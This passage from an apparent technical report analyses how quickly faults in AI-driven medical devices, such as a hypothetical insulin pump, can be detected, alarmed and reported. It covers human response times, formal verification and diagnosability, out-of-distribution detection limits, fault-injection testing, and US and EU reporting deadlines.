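With eight hours of use a night, the loose threshold wakes the parent with a false alarm about every 12 nights, and the medium one about every four months. The loose threshold misses almost no faults, but it protects the fewest children because half the parents have stopped responding in time. With different response rates, the strict or loose threshold could protect the most children, so a manufacturer has to measure how parents respond after months of alarms, as well as the monitor's accuracy, before choosing a threshold.

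### Drivers who have stopped watching the road

Someone who trusts the alarm may still not be ready to act on it. A parent who sets every insulin dose by hand knows how much the child has had and why. After a year of good automatic dosing, the parent has no reason to keep track and has to work it out at 02:16. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge "situation awareness", and people who rely on automation tend to lose it.

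*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 papers on cars that drive themselves but may ask the driver to take over. Across 520 cases from earlier research, the average time from the request to the driver's first conscious steering or braking ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Takeover times typically have a long tail of slow responses, so Liang and colleagues warn that a limit based on averages leaves slower drivers too little time.

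A mean and a standard deviation give little information about that tail. In one study they cite, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84. A ten-second limit is 3.08 standard deviations above that mean. By Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution, at most 1/(1 + *k*²) of values can lie *k* or more standard deviations above the mean, which here is 9.5%. The true share of drivers who need more than ten seconds is probably much smaller, but the mean and standard deviation can't prove it, so an engineer needs the individual times.

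When drivers have little time to take over, they react sooner but tend to overreact. More time helps up to a point, but drivers may take a very early request for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how long a particular driver will need and adding a buffer. That works only if the car detects the problem early enough to give the driver that much time.

Drivers may also respond faster in experiments than they would on the road. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a simulator test at 100 km/h in which the request to take over came seven seconds, or about 194 metres, before a collision. Participants were busy with a memory task, but the researchers had briefed them on the system's limits, and each request came within a minute of the automation starting. They therefore had more reason to expect a request than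 a driver who has spent two hours on a quiet motorway.

### Alerts that say only "uncertain"

A takeover request at least makes clear what the driver has to do. An AI monitor that reports "uncertain" leaves the parent to find out whether the sensor, the dose or the child's response to insulin is the problem. Nurses at the hospital that Bonafide and colleagues studied had a similar problem with ordinary alarms. The text message sent to a nurse's phone gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse had to go and look.

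More informative alerts can speed up responses, at least in simulation. In *Faster clinical response to the onset of adverse events*, each nurse faced 30 alarms with a wearable aid for sorting them and 30 without it, and only three in each set were important. The aid improved the median nurse's response to the important alarms by 118%. The experiment measured speed and used ordinary clinical alarms, so it doesn't show that a warning about an AI system's confidence leads to better decisions.

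The figures for the brain-bleed monitor described earlier don't show this either, because they are calculated as if the radiologist reads every flagged scan correctly. A proper test would have radiologists read the same scans with and without the warnings, then compare their final diagnoses with the correct ones. It would have to count both the errors the warnings prevented and the correct AI answers they led radiologists to abandon. For the pump, an "uncertain" alert should prompt the parent to do a finger-prick test and show how much extra insulin the child may have had, since a normal reading at 02:16 doesn't rule out low glucose at 03:00.

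### A car rule that allows for no response

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) governs automated lane keeping, which steers, accelerates and brakes a car on motorway-type roads at up to 130 km/h. It requires the car to cope when the driver doesn't respond:

1. When the system detects a failure that stops it meeting the regulation, it must immediately ask the driver to take over, using a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. It keeps driving in the meantime.
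2. Within four seconds, the request must become more insistent and include vibration if the car is moving.
3. If the driver still hasn't taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no sooner than ten seconds after the request. It switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a standstill, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It may change lanes to reach a safer stopping place if it is capable of doing so.

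At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking to a stop at the normal limit then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. Unless the car slows earlier, the system has to keep driving safely for about 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after detecting its failure. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the system must issue the request early enough for the car to stop before the exit even if the driver never responds.

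The ten seconds are a minimum wait before the car begins stopping, and the regulation isn't based on the assumption that every driver can take over in that time. After a severe failure, the car may begin stopping at once. If a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

The car also has to check in advance that someone is available. It must have detected at least two kinds of signs, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it asks the driver to take over. If a driver falls asleep and each check takes as long as the rule allows, the car begins to stop 55 seconds later at the earliest. Taking hold of the wheel ends the request only if the system also confirms that the driver is attentive, for example because they are looking at the road. A tap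 on a phone's "silence" button is much weaker evidence that a parent is awake and dealing with the problem.

All of this depends on the system detecting its own failure. A network that fails to detect a stopped lorry triggers no request. The damaged system must also still be able to drive during the wait, but the regulation states that the system may no longer meet the requirements after a severe failure.

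These times come from the version in force since 4 January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions a change to the takeover times. On 28 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) received the draft of a broader regulation on automated driving, and countries have six months from its notification to object. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposed fifth supplement that would exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if they are approved under the new regulation.

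The pump could copy the availability check by asking the parent at bedtime to confirm that they are on duty, and using the fixed insulin schedule if nobody confirms. It can also copy the manoeuvre by stopping the insulin before anyone responds. If little excess insulin has gone in by then, the parent only has to restore insulin by 05:10. Even in the slowest ward group that Bonafide and colleagues filmed, nurses had answered 95% of alarms within 70 minutes, so a slow responder can realistically meet a deadline three hours away but not one 19 minutes away.

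### Another person as the backup

Hospitals usually plan for a missed alarm by passing it to another nurse. In the Dutch unit, 52% of nurses wanted alarms to go to a "buddy" nurse when they were busy, but they rarely told the buddy before starting other care. The buddy may be busy too, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* notes that alarms from several patients can sound at once, forcing nurses to choose between them.

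Relatives who are awake and nearby can call staff when an alarm sounds. In *Implementing the IMPALA continuous monitoring system for paediatric critical care in Malawi*, a caregiver describes hearing an alarm as the child's oxygen fell and calling the nurse, who increased the supply. But 49% of caregivers in the study said they hadn't heard the alarms during their child's stay, and nurses sometimes turned the alarms off.

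Adding a second person may also change how the first one behaves. In Philadelphia, nurses responded faster when no family member was with the child, perhaps because they expected a relative who was there to call them if needed. The same could happen with two parents who both get the alarm, if each assumes that the other will get up. A manufacturer therefore has to test the parents together, with the same phones and the same rule about who goes first, rather than measure each one alone and multiply their chances of missing an alarm.

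Everyone on the list may fail to respond. A car under Regulation 157 ends the sequence by stopping itself. A hospital or a household also needs a last step that doesn't rely on anyone waking up. If the device has none, calling more people makes an unanswered alarm less likely but doesn't rule it out.

### What anyone can promise about people

A hospital can commit to a maximum number of patients per nurse, name a deputy for every break, and check both on each shift. Staffing seems to matter, since the Philadelphia nurses responded faster when they had only one patient. But the hospital can't promise that a nurse will reach the bed within three minutes every time, because the nurse may be resuscitating someone else.

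A pump manufacturer can measure how often parents respond, even though it doesn't control who is at home. Suppose it sends one unannounced night-time test alarm to each of 59 randomly chosen households, and every parent responds within five minutes. If the true success rate were below 95%, a result that good would happen less than 5% of the time, so the manufacturer can claim a rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence. To make the same claim with one late response, it needs to test 93 households. To claim a rate of at least 99% at the same confidence, it needs 299 households with no late responses.

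These numbers hold only for households like the ones tested. Fifty-nine alarms in one home would show only how that family responds, and parents in their first week with a pump may be more alert than they will be after a year of false alarms. The tests should therefore include households that have used the pump for months. Tests should also be rare, because each one gets a parent up at night for another false alarm.

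The manufacturer might then promise that at least 95% of parents in tested conditions respond within five minutes, and that the pump stops the insulin by itself whether or not they respond. It would have to state how it ran the test and how often the pump raises false alarms. It can't guarantee that every parent will respond within the slowest time measured in the test, because the next parent may sleep through the alarm.

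## Proving the time bound, and the faults for which none can be proved

Engineers can prove some of the time limits because they designed the pump and its alarm path and can write down every step each may take, but nobody can prove that a parent will wake within five minutes. Engineers can also use the mathematics behind these proofs to identify faults that no monitor can reliably recognise before the deadline.

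### Checking every run of a model

Engineers often write such a description as a timed automaton, a diagram of the states a system can be in, with clocks that measure time. Conditions on the clocks determine when the system may or must change state. In a model of the child's pump, one state might be "waiting for a dose", with a clock that starts when a glucose reading arrives and a rule that the pump must leave the state within 10 seconds. A run is one possible history of the model, including the time of every step.

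An alarm must follow every fault of a listed kind within some time *T*. To check this, the engineer adds a clock that starts at the fault, and a state called "Bad" that the model can enter only if the clock reaches *T* before an alarm sounds. A program called a model checker then searches all the model's runs for one that reaches Bad. If there is none, the time limit holds for every run of the model, including those nobody thought to test. Otherwise, the program prints the run it found so the engineer can see what went wrong.

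A clock can show infinitely many values, so the program groups together values that allow the same future steps. That leaves a finite number of combinations to search. Cassez (2010), in *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, gives the maximum for a model with *L* states, *X* clocks and a largest time constant of *K*:

*L × X! × 2^X × K^X*

A model with ten states, three clocks and a largest constant of 60 has at most about 100 million combinations. A fourth clock raises the maximum to about 50 billion, so engineers model only what affects the timing.

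The earlier promise was that the parent's phone would ring within six minutes if the neural network stopped producing doses. In the worst case, the network stops just after setting a dose. The next reading arrives five minutes later, the pump detects the missing dose 10 seconds after that, and the alarm gets through on the third attempt, up to 30 seconds later. The phone rings within 5 minutes 40 seconds, so the promise seems to hold.

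But if the model also allows the sensor's radio link to lose a reading, the checker would find a run in which the phone rings after 10 minutes 40 seconds, because the pump starts timing only when a reading arrives. The engineer could have the pump start timing at the last dose instead, which restores the bound of 5 minutes 40 seconds but wakes the parent whenever a reading goes missing. Otherwise, the engineer has to state in the promise that it assumes no lost readings.

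### Verifying a pacemaker

Pacemakers are a common medical test case for this method. They send electrical pulses to the heart at set intervals, and failure to do so may be fatal, according to *End to End Verification and Validation with SPIN* (2013). Boston Scientific published the specification of an older pacemaker so that researchers could try to verify it in a challenge that McMaster University hosted from 2007.

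*Show, Don't Tell* (2024) describes a 2012 pacemaker model in UPPAAL, a model checker for timed automata. Its creators checked several complex features, including two that depend on how the heart and the pacemaker affect each other:

- Pacemaker-mediated tachycardia is a fast heartbeat that the device itself keeps going. A pulse to the lower chambers travels back to the upper ones, and the pacemaker mistakes it for a natural beat and sends another pulse.
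- Mode switching stops the pacemaker from following the upper chambers when they beat abnormally fast.

In the first case, every pulse may meet the pacemaker's timing rules while the heart beats too fast. A model of the pacemaker alone can't reveal this. *Real-Time Systems Modeling and Analysis* (2018) therefore calls for a model of the heart as well, and cites one that Jiang and colleagues built from timed automata.

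A proof that the phone rings after a missing dose is much easier to trust than a proof about the child's glucose, because it doesn't need a similar model of the child's body, whose response to insulin varies from day to day.

The 2012 team built its pacemaker model by hand. A proof about such a model doesn't cover mistakes in the device's code or a component that takes longer than the model allows, so engineers have to check for those separately.

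### Devices that share a network

The pump, the phone and the server between them may come from different makers. *Specification and Verification of Timing Properties in Interoperable Medical Systems* (Zarneshan, Ghassemi and colleagues, 2020) addresses this problem in hospitals. In one of its examples, an app monitors a patient receiving an opioid from a pump and must stop the pump within a set time if the patient's condition gets worse.

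Their method divides the overall time limit into smaller limits that each device can check for itself. What remains is a limit on the network:

*network delay ≤ how long the data stay valid − how much validity the receiver needs − the sender's own delay*

Suppose a blood oxygen reading is valid for 10 seconds, the app needs it to have at least 4 seconds left when it arrives, and the sensor's software takes up to 1 second to send it. The network then has at most 5 seconds to deliver it.

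A network that meets this limit with one device may miss it when several devices send messages at once. The model checker therefore tries every order in which the messages could arrive. Zarneshan and colleagues also merged states that are equivalent for the timing limits, and proved that this doesn't change the result. Their method assumes that each device meets its own limits. For a device that contains a neural network, that assumption depends on deadline checks like those described earlier.

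### The exact condition for recognising a fault

The pump can detect a missing dose directly, but it can detect many other faults only through their effects. In 1995, Sampath and colleagues worked out when this indirect detection is possible for systems that move in discrete steps, and in 2002 Tripakis extended the theory to timed automata. Cassez gives one condition that covers both kinds of system.

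The trace of a run is the part a monitor can see, meaning the visible events and the times between them. A system is Δ-diagnosable if some monitor can recognise every fault by the time it is Δ old, without ever raising a false alarm. Such a monitor exists exactly when:

*{traces of runs with a fault at least Δ old} ∩ {traces of fault-free runs} = ∅*

A run whose fault is at least Δ old must not look the same to the monitor as any fault-free run. If two such runs did look the same, the monitor would have to sound the alarm in both, which is a false alarm in the fault-free run, or in neither, which misses the fault. If there is no such pair, the monitor can sound the alarm whenever the trace matches no fault-free run.

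Cassez illustrates this with a small system from Tripakis that produces a signal *a* and later a signal *b*. Let *a* mean that the pump's motor has started and *b* that it has finished, with times in seconds. A healthy motor always finishes within three seconds.

In the first version, the timing constant is 3, and a faulty motor always takes more than three seconds. If *b* comes after more than three seconds, the motor must be faulty. The system is diagnosable within three seconds but not within two, because a monitor can't detect that *b* is late until three seconds have passed.

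In the second version, the constant is 2, and both a healthy motor and a faulty one may finish after 2.7 seconds. In either case, the monitor records *a*, then *b* 2.7 seconds later, and nothing afterwards. Waiting longer doesn't distinguish the two runs, so the system isn't diagnosable for any Δ.

A model checker can apply the condition to much larger systems:

1. Make two copies of the model, one that can have a fault and one that can't.
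2. Run them side by side, requiring both to produce the same visible events at the same times.
3. Start a clock when the first copy has a fault, and search for a pair of runs in which the clock reaches Δ.

If the search finds a pair, no monitor can meet the limit without false alarms; otherwise, the limit holds for the model. Repeating the search with different values of Δ gives the shortest possible detection delay, which the engineer can compare with the time budget. For timed automata, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so every known search method can take exponentially longer as the model grows.

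The condition also assumes that the monitor watches continuously. In *Predictability of Event Occurrences in Timed Systems*, Cassez and Grastien (2013) study the related problem of predicting a fault before it occurs, and show that checking only at intervals can shorten the warning. In their example, a monitor that checks at exactly time 2 can give four time units of warning. If it checks every 0.6 units, the check at 1.8 is too early and the next, at 2.4, leaves only 3.6 units. Checking once per unit gives the full four, because one check falls at exactly time 2. The child's pump gets a reading only every five minutes, so waiting for the next reading can use up minutes of its time budget.

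### Two nights that look the same

Suppose the network in the child's pump starts tripling the doses at 02:00 on two nights. (The details are illustrative.) On the first night, the child has eaten a fatty supper, whose sugar will start to reach the blood at 02:20. The larger doses are right, and they keep the child's glucose near 134 mg/dL. On the second night, the child has eaten a light supper, and the same doses are dangerous. The pump has no record of meals, and its glucose readings are the same on both nights up to 02:20.

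The extra insulin takes 20 minutes to act. The first reading that can differ comes at 02:25, when the child's glucose is still near 134 on the first night and has fallen to 124 on the second. But the monitor has to flag the fault by 02:24 for the parent to respond in time. Before 02:25, the two nights have the same trace, so no monitor that receives only the readings, the doses and the network's internal values can tell them apart. Even at 02:25, a difference of 10 mg/dL might be sensor error.

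A more sophisticated monitor doesn't help. If it sounds the alarm with probability *q* given this trace, it catches a share *q* of the dangerous nights and raises a false alarm on the same share of the harmless ones. To catch 99% of the dangerous nights, it must also wake the parent on 99% of the harmless ones.

The hourly limit described earlier would still block the doses on both nights, which is probably the right choice when a wrong dose could kill. The manufacturer can then prove a time limit for detecting *tripled* doses, but not for detecting *wrong* doses without false alarms.

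A brain scan with a faint bleed may differ from every healthy scan, so it may contain the information needed to detect a wrong answer. But proving a time limit this way requires a complete model of which scans contain a bleed, and a hospital with such a model could use it instead of the AI. Without one, nobody can prove that a monitor will catch every missed bleed, even if it performs well in tests.

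### More sensors, more models and later answers

Giving the monitor more information can make it possible to detect every fault within a time bound. *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) gives an example in which a monitor that observes signals *a*, *b* and *c* can detect every fault within three time units. A monitor that observes only *b* can't, because *b* can arrive at time 3 with or without a fault. Only *a* distinguishes a faulty run from a fault-free one, so the monitor has to observe it.

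The added sensor must measure something that differs before the deadline. A second glucose sensor wouldn't help with the two suppers, because the child's glucose is the same on both nights until 02:20. A record of what the child ate would help, if the parent entered it correctly.

It also matters where the extra information goes. *The Complexity of Codiagnosability for Discrete Event and Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) considers several monitors that each see part of a system and don't share what they see. For each fault, at least one monitor must be able to recognise it alone. Suppose the pump's software is stuck on an old reading of 180 with a false new time stamp, while the phone correctly receives 134 from the sensor. Each value is plausible, and only a comparison reveals the fault, so one monitor must receive both readings.

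A second model that uses the same readings can correct the first when it has misread the data, but it can't recover information that the data never contained. Even those corrections are unreliable, as the shared misses in the brain-bleed study showed. A manufacturer can measure how often a second model helps, but that gives a probability and not a fixed time limit.

A fault may become recognisable once the right answer is known, but the time spent waiting for that answer counts towards Δ. A 30-day wait for a diagnosis may be acceptable when the fault is a slow loss of accuracy, but not when it is an overdose with a 30-minute deadline.

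The manufacturer can also restrict the conditions of use. If it allows automatic dosing only after a light supper, the first of the two nights can't occur, and tripled doses at 02:00 always indicate a fault. The condition for diagnosability then holds because the restriction has removed the matching fault-free run. But if the pump can't check that the child ate a light supper, the time limit depends on the parent following the rule.

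The manufacturer can also limit the guarantee to listed kinds of fault. Each must be something the pump can observe, such as "no new dose within 5 minutes 10 seconds" or "more than 0.8 units in an hour". A guarantee for "doses that are too large for the child" would bring back the problem of the two suppers. The list shows the buyer where another safeguard is necessary, although it doesn't help the pump detect unlisted faults.

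### When a monitor can learn to spot unusual inputs

Some conditions of use are hard to write as a rule. A manufacturer might want to allow automatic dosing only when the readings resemble the training data, and train a monitor on recorded nights to check this. The monitor's training would include only ordinary readings, but it would later have to recognise unusual ones.

*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) extends a 2022 paper by Zhen Fang and others and studies when a system can learn to detect unusual inputs from ordinary examples. It defines the task as learnable if some training method gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error as the number of ordinary examples grows. The method must do so at a guaranteed rate for every combination of ordinary and unusual inputs under consideration.

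If every combination is possible, the task isn't learnable for any monitor whose rules differ in what they flag, because ordinary and unusual readings can overlap. When the same pattern of readings can be either, accepting it causes misses and rejecting it causes false alarms. The better choice depends on how common the unusual cases are, which can't be learned from ordinary examples. The task is learnable only if the lowest combined error equals the weighted sum of the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, and overlap generally prevents this.

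Zhen Fang and colleagues proved that the task can be unlearnable even without overlap, because unusual inputs may lie anywhere among the ordinary ones without coinciding with them. For monitors built from standard fully connected neural networks, the task without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

The child's pump, with its 300^24 possible inputs, technically meets this requirement, but the manufacturer could record only a tiny fraction of those inputs, so the result has little practical use. A more useful theorem covers a finite list of ordinary conditions and requires inputs to lie within a bounded range, as glucose readings do. The task is then learnable exactly when, for each condition, a single rule can come arbitrarily close to both the lowest false-alarm rate and the lowest miss rate, whatever unusual inputs it receives.

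Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, use a weaker definition, in which the number of examples a method needs may depend on the particular case. They found that a lack of overlap still isn't enough, which disproved a conjecture by Zhen Fang's team. Stronger assumptions do make the task learnable:

| Assumption about ordinary and unusual inputs | Learnable? |
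|---|---|
| They don't overlap | Not in general |
| A gap of at least a known size separates them | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the density of one group varies smoothly, within known limits | Yes |
| They don't overlap, and the ordinary inputs form a region without holes or dents | Not in general, if each input has two or more measurements |

For the second and third rows, the manufacturer can also calculate in advance how many examples are enough, provided it knows a limit on how widely the ordinary inputs spread.

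Where a gap separates ordinary inputs from unusual ones, the monitor accepts a new input only if its distance from some recorded ordinary input is no larger than the gap. It therefore never accepts an unusual input, and its false alarms become rarer as the manufacturer records more ordinary nights. The guarantee depends entirely on the gap being real. If an unusual night can differ from an ordinary one by less than the manufacturer assumed, the monitor may accept it.

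These results help explain why unusual-input monitors can do well on test collections and still have no general guarantee. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real data and common tests may have favourable properties, such as a clear gap. But even a perfect monitor of this kind wouldn't help on the two supper nights, because the readings on both could be ordinary.

### Combining the probabilities

When no fixed limit is available for a step, the manufacturer can still use a probability. Suppose that in at most 5% of fault cases, detection takes longer than its time limit or doesn't happen. Delivery misses its limit in at most 0.1% of cases, and the parent's response in at most 10%. (These figures are illustrative.) As before, the chance that at least one of them fails is at most the sum, whether or not they fail independently:

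*5% + 0.1% + 10% = 15.1%*

The whole chain therefore meets the deadline in at least 84.9% of cases, as long as the three time limits plus the time the remedy needs to work fit within the time available. Adding the steps' failure probabilities counts a case twice if two steps fail in it, so the sum can overstate the risk but not understate it.

If the failures were independent, the figure would be 0.95 × 0.999 × 0.90, or about 85.4%. The manufacturer would gain only half a percentage point from an assumption that is hard to defend. A power cut, for example, could disconnect the phone and turn off the hall light the parent needs to reach the child.

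By the same sum, perfect delivery would raise the guaranteed figure only from 84.9% to 85%, while halving the parent's failures would raise it to 89.9%. If the pump automatically stops the insulin while the excess is still small, immediate protection depends only on detection, and the figure rises to 95%.

A proved time limit can go into the same calculation. Suppose a model checker proves that a connected phone always rings within one minute. If the phone is disconnected in one fault case in 1,000, delivery fails in at most 0.1% of cases. If the model is accurate, the proof adds risk only through its assumptions.

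All three percentages have to describe the same kind of case. A 5% miss rate for sensor faults can't be used in a calculation about wrong doses after exercise.

The uncertainties in the measurements also add up. If tests support each of the three limits with 95% confidence, the confidence that all three are correct may be as low as 85%. To be 95% confident in all three, the manufacturer needs about 98.3% confidence in each, which requires more tests.

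### Testing with deliberate faults

Engineers can check a model and measure a miss rate by deliberately causing faults, a method called fault injection. They might freeze the pump's network, delay its answers or multiply its doses by three, then record whether the alarm sounds within the time limit.

Suppose there are no misses in 300 independent trials. The reasoning is the same as for the test alarms in parents' homes. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of such a good result would be:

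*0.99^300 ≈ 4.9%*

The manufacturer can therefore claim a miss rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If there are no misses, this upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials, so a claim of 0.1% needs about 3,000 trials. If there is one miss, the manufacturer needs 473 trials in total to support the 1% claim.

The trials have to be independent. Freezing the network 300 times during the same recorded night mostly repeats one trial. The engineers should choose the night, the moment of the fault and the state of the phone at random, in proportion to how often each occurs in real use. They also have to decide whether to measure the miss rate for each kind of fault or for a mix of kinds. If the 300 trials consist of 100 frozen networks, 100 delayed answers and 100 tripled doses, they support a miss rate below about 3% for each kind, and the 1% figure applies only to an equal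 mix of the three.

Random trials can easily miss the worst case. In the six-minute example, the longest delay occurs when the network stops just after a dose and the first two alarm messages fail. If the network stops at a random moment, the chance that this falls in the first 10 seconds of a five-minute cycle is one in 30. If the chance that both messages fail is one in 100, independently of when the network stops, the worst case occurs about once in 3,000 trials. A model checker would find it at once. Trials, however, can show that the model is wrong. One measured delay of seven minutes would disprove a model whose longest delay is 5 minutes 40 seconds, even if the other 299 trials were fast.

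The result applies only to the kinds of fault the engineers injected. A pump could pass all 300 trials in which they froze the network and still miss every wrong dose that looks correct.

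## Telling the manufacturer, other users and the regulator

The parent protects one child by stopping the pump at 02:25. A loose wire might affect only that pump, but every pump with the same software version runs an identical copy of the neural network and will make the same mistake when it gets the same readings. Other families therefore need a second notification, which goes through the manufacturer and can take days or months.

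Suppose 10,000 children use the faulty version, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per night of a dangerous overdose. (All the pump figures in this section are illustrative.) That makes about ten overdoses a night, so there will have been about 20 if the manufacturer switches every pump to the fixed insulin schedule after two days, and about 300 if it takes 30 days.

A rarer fault harms fewer children but can take years to discover. If each child's chance of an overdose is one in a million per night, an overdose happens about every 100 nights. If only one parent in ten recognises the pump as the cause and reports it, the first report comes after about 1,000 nights on average.

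### From the parent to other families

The parent has no legal duty to report the fault. In the US, consumers may report voluntarily, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Reporting* (2021). Article 87 of the EU's main law on medical devices, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), requires governments to encourage patients and health workers to report. The duties that the EU's AI Act places on users of AI systems don't cover purely personal use, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline* (2026) shows. A parent who has treated the child may blame the low glucose on an afternoon of swimming and never tell the manufacturer.

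If the parent phones the manufacturer's helpline in the morning, the US reporting period can start at once. A manufacturer "becomes aware" of an event when any employee has information that reasonably suggests the event is reportable. The person who answers the phone counts, even if they don't pass the call on.

The company then decides whether it has to report. US rules cover deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they recurred. A child who got sugar in time has probably had no serious injury, so the decision depends on the malfunction. The company needn't report it if a qualified person, such as a doctor or a biomedical engineer, reasonably concludes that a recurrence would be unlikely to cause serious harm. The EU rule is stricter, because a manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must report it.

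US manufacturers must also investigate each event and evaluate its cause (*If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations). For a neural network, that means rerunning it on that night's readings, which is possible only if the pump stored them.

At this point, the other families still haven't been told about the fault. If a US manufacturer corrects a device, such as with a software update, or removes it, and does so to reduce a health risk, it must report this to the FDA within 10 working days of starting, under eCFR's *Reports of corrections and removals*. This deadline doesn't limit how long the manufacturer can take to decide whether to act. In the EU, the manufacturer must report a corrective action before starting it, unless the action is too urgent to wait.

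Public notices can come long after a company first warns its customers. The FDA's notice about the Tandem Mobi came more than six months after the company's letter. The pump's app could reach most families the same evening with an instruction such as "Use the fixed schedule tonight". The manufacturer could then phone any family whose app doesn't confirm the message.

### Deadlines in US and EU law

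The table gives the main reporting deadlines. The five-day US rule comes from eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, in which circumstances must I submit a 5-day report?*, and the AI Act's deadlines come from the European Commission's *Article 73* page. In the AI Act, the "provider" is usually the company that developed the system, and the "deployer" is whoever uses it professionally, such as a hospital.

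| Law | Who reports to whom | Event | Limit | Clock starts when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US device rules | Hospital to manufacturer, and also to the FDA after a death | Death or serious injury | 10 work days | Medical staff learn of the event |
| US device rules | Manufacturer to FDA | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 calendar days | Any employee learns of the event |
| US device rules | Manufacturer to FDA | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | 5 work days | A manager or a member of the reporting staff learns that action is necessary |
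| EU device law | Manufacturer to national authority | Serious incident | 15 days | The manufacturer learns of the incident |
| EU device law | Manufacturer to national authority | Death or unexpected serious decline in health | 10 days | The manufacturer learns of the incident |
| EU device law | Manufacturer to national authority | Serious public health threat | 2 days | The manufacturer learns of the threat |
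| EU AI Act | Provider to national authority | Serious incident | 15 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it |
| EU AI Act | Provider to national authority | Death | 10 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it |
| EU AI Act | Provider to national authority | Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The provider or, where applicable, the deployer learns of it |

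These are outer limits, since both EU laws require a company to report immediately once it has established a link between the product and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They also allow an incomplete first report, so a company can't delay because its investigation is unfinished.

Delays add up when a report passes through several organisations. Suppose an AI system in a US hospital misses a brain bleed on a Monday, the patient suffers permanent damage, and staff realise that day that the AI contributed to the injury. The hospital has 10 work days to tell the manufacturer, which is 14 calendar days if there are no holidays. The manufacturer then has 30 days to tell the FDA, so the FDA may not hear of the case until day 44. If 200 hospitals each use the software on 50 scans a day, it will have processed 440,000 scans by then.

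A near miss may never be reported. According to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*, hospitals don't have to report malfunctions that have not killed or seriously injured anyone. If a radiologist catches the missed bleed in time, the hospital can choose whether to tell the manufacturer. Some manufacturers may also send the FDA quarterly summaries of adverse events, so a malfunction early in a quarter could go unreported to the FDA for about three months.

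### What the AI Act adds for medical devices

Under Article 73, the AI Act's reporting deadlines apply to only one kind of serious incident involving medical devices, a breach of obligations "intended to protect fundamental rights" (quoted in *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act*). An AI system that read scans much less accurately for one ethnic group, for example, might break anti-discrimination law and have to be reported. Harm to health is still reported under medical device law, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025).

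A hospital's duties under the Act could make more difference. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to monitor a high-risk AI system. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must inform the provider "immediately", which the Commission interprets in draft guidance as within 24 hours. EU device law only requires governments to encourage such reports from health workers, so a firm 24-hour duty would be a large improvement. But it is unclear whether the duty covers harm from medical devices. The limit in Article 73 applies to reports to authorities, which suggests that hospitals must still tell the provider. Taylor Wessing, however, reads the draft guidance as leaving all health incidents to device law.

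Hospitals will not have to follow Article 26 for AI in medical devices until 2 August 2028. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, amended the AI Act. *Article 113* now applies the Act's main rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, including Article 26, a year later than planned. Article 73 is in another chapter but covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies medical devices as high-risk also applies only from August 2028. Article 73 therefore seems to have no practical effect on these devices before then.

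Manufacturers wanted more than a delay. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* describes the political agreement of May 2026 that led to the Omnibus. The European Parliament had proposed moving devices to a part of the Act where device law would take precedence, but the final compromise rejected this and instead lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where device law already has an equivalent. It also narrows the high-risk category. A feature that only reminds the parent to order supplies would probably fall outside that category, but the dosing network would remain high-risk.

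The question is still open, because a Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the primary framework for medical AI after all.

### A clock that starts with awareness

All these limits run from the moment when somebody knows about the event. The total time before other users get a warning is:

*time to recognise the fault + time to report it + time to warn other users*

The law mainly limits the middle term. If the pump gives too much insulin after exercise, and every parent mistakes the resulting low glucose for a normal effect of exercise, the first term could last for years without anyone missing a legal deadline. The reporting rules therefore don't limit how long a wrong dose that looks plausible can go unreported.

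US rules require manufacturers to have written procedures for identifying reportable events in a "timely and effective" way. They also recognise that a company may learn about a public danger from a trend analysis. But the reporting rules don't set a deadline for noticing a trend.

### Recalls and the TruDi reports

According to Reuters, an August 2025 study in JAMA Health Forum by researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls. Of those recalls, 43% came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

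The early recalls suggest that testing before sale missed problems that soon showed up in use. They don't show how often the AI was at fault, because a manufacturer may recall an AI device over a battery or a label. An early recall is partly good news, since somebody found the problem within a year. A device with no recalls may be safe, or it may have a fault nobody has recognised.

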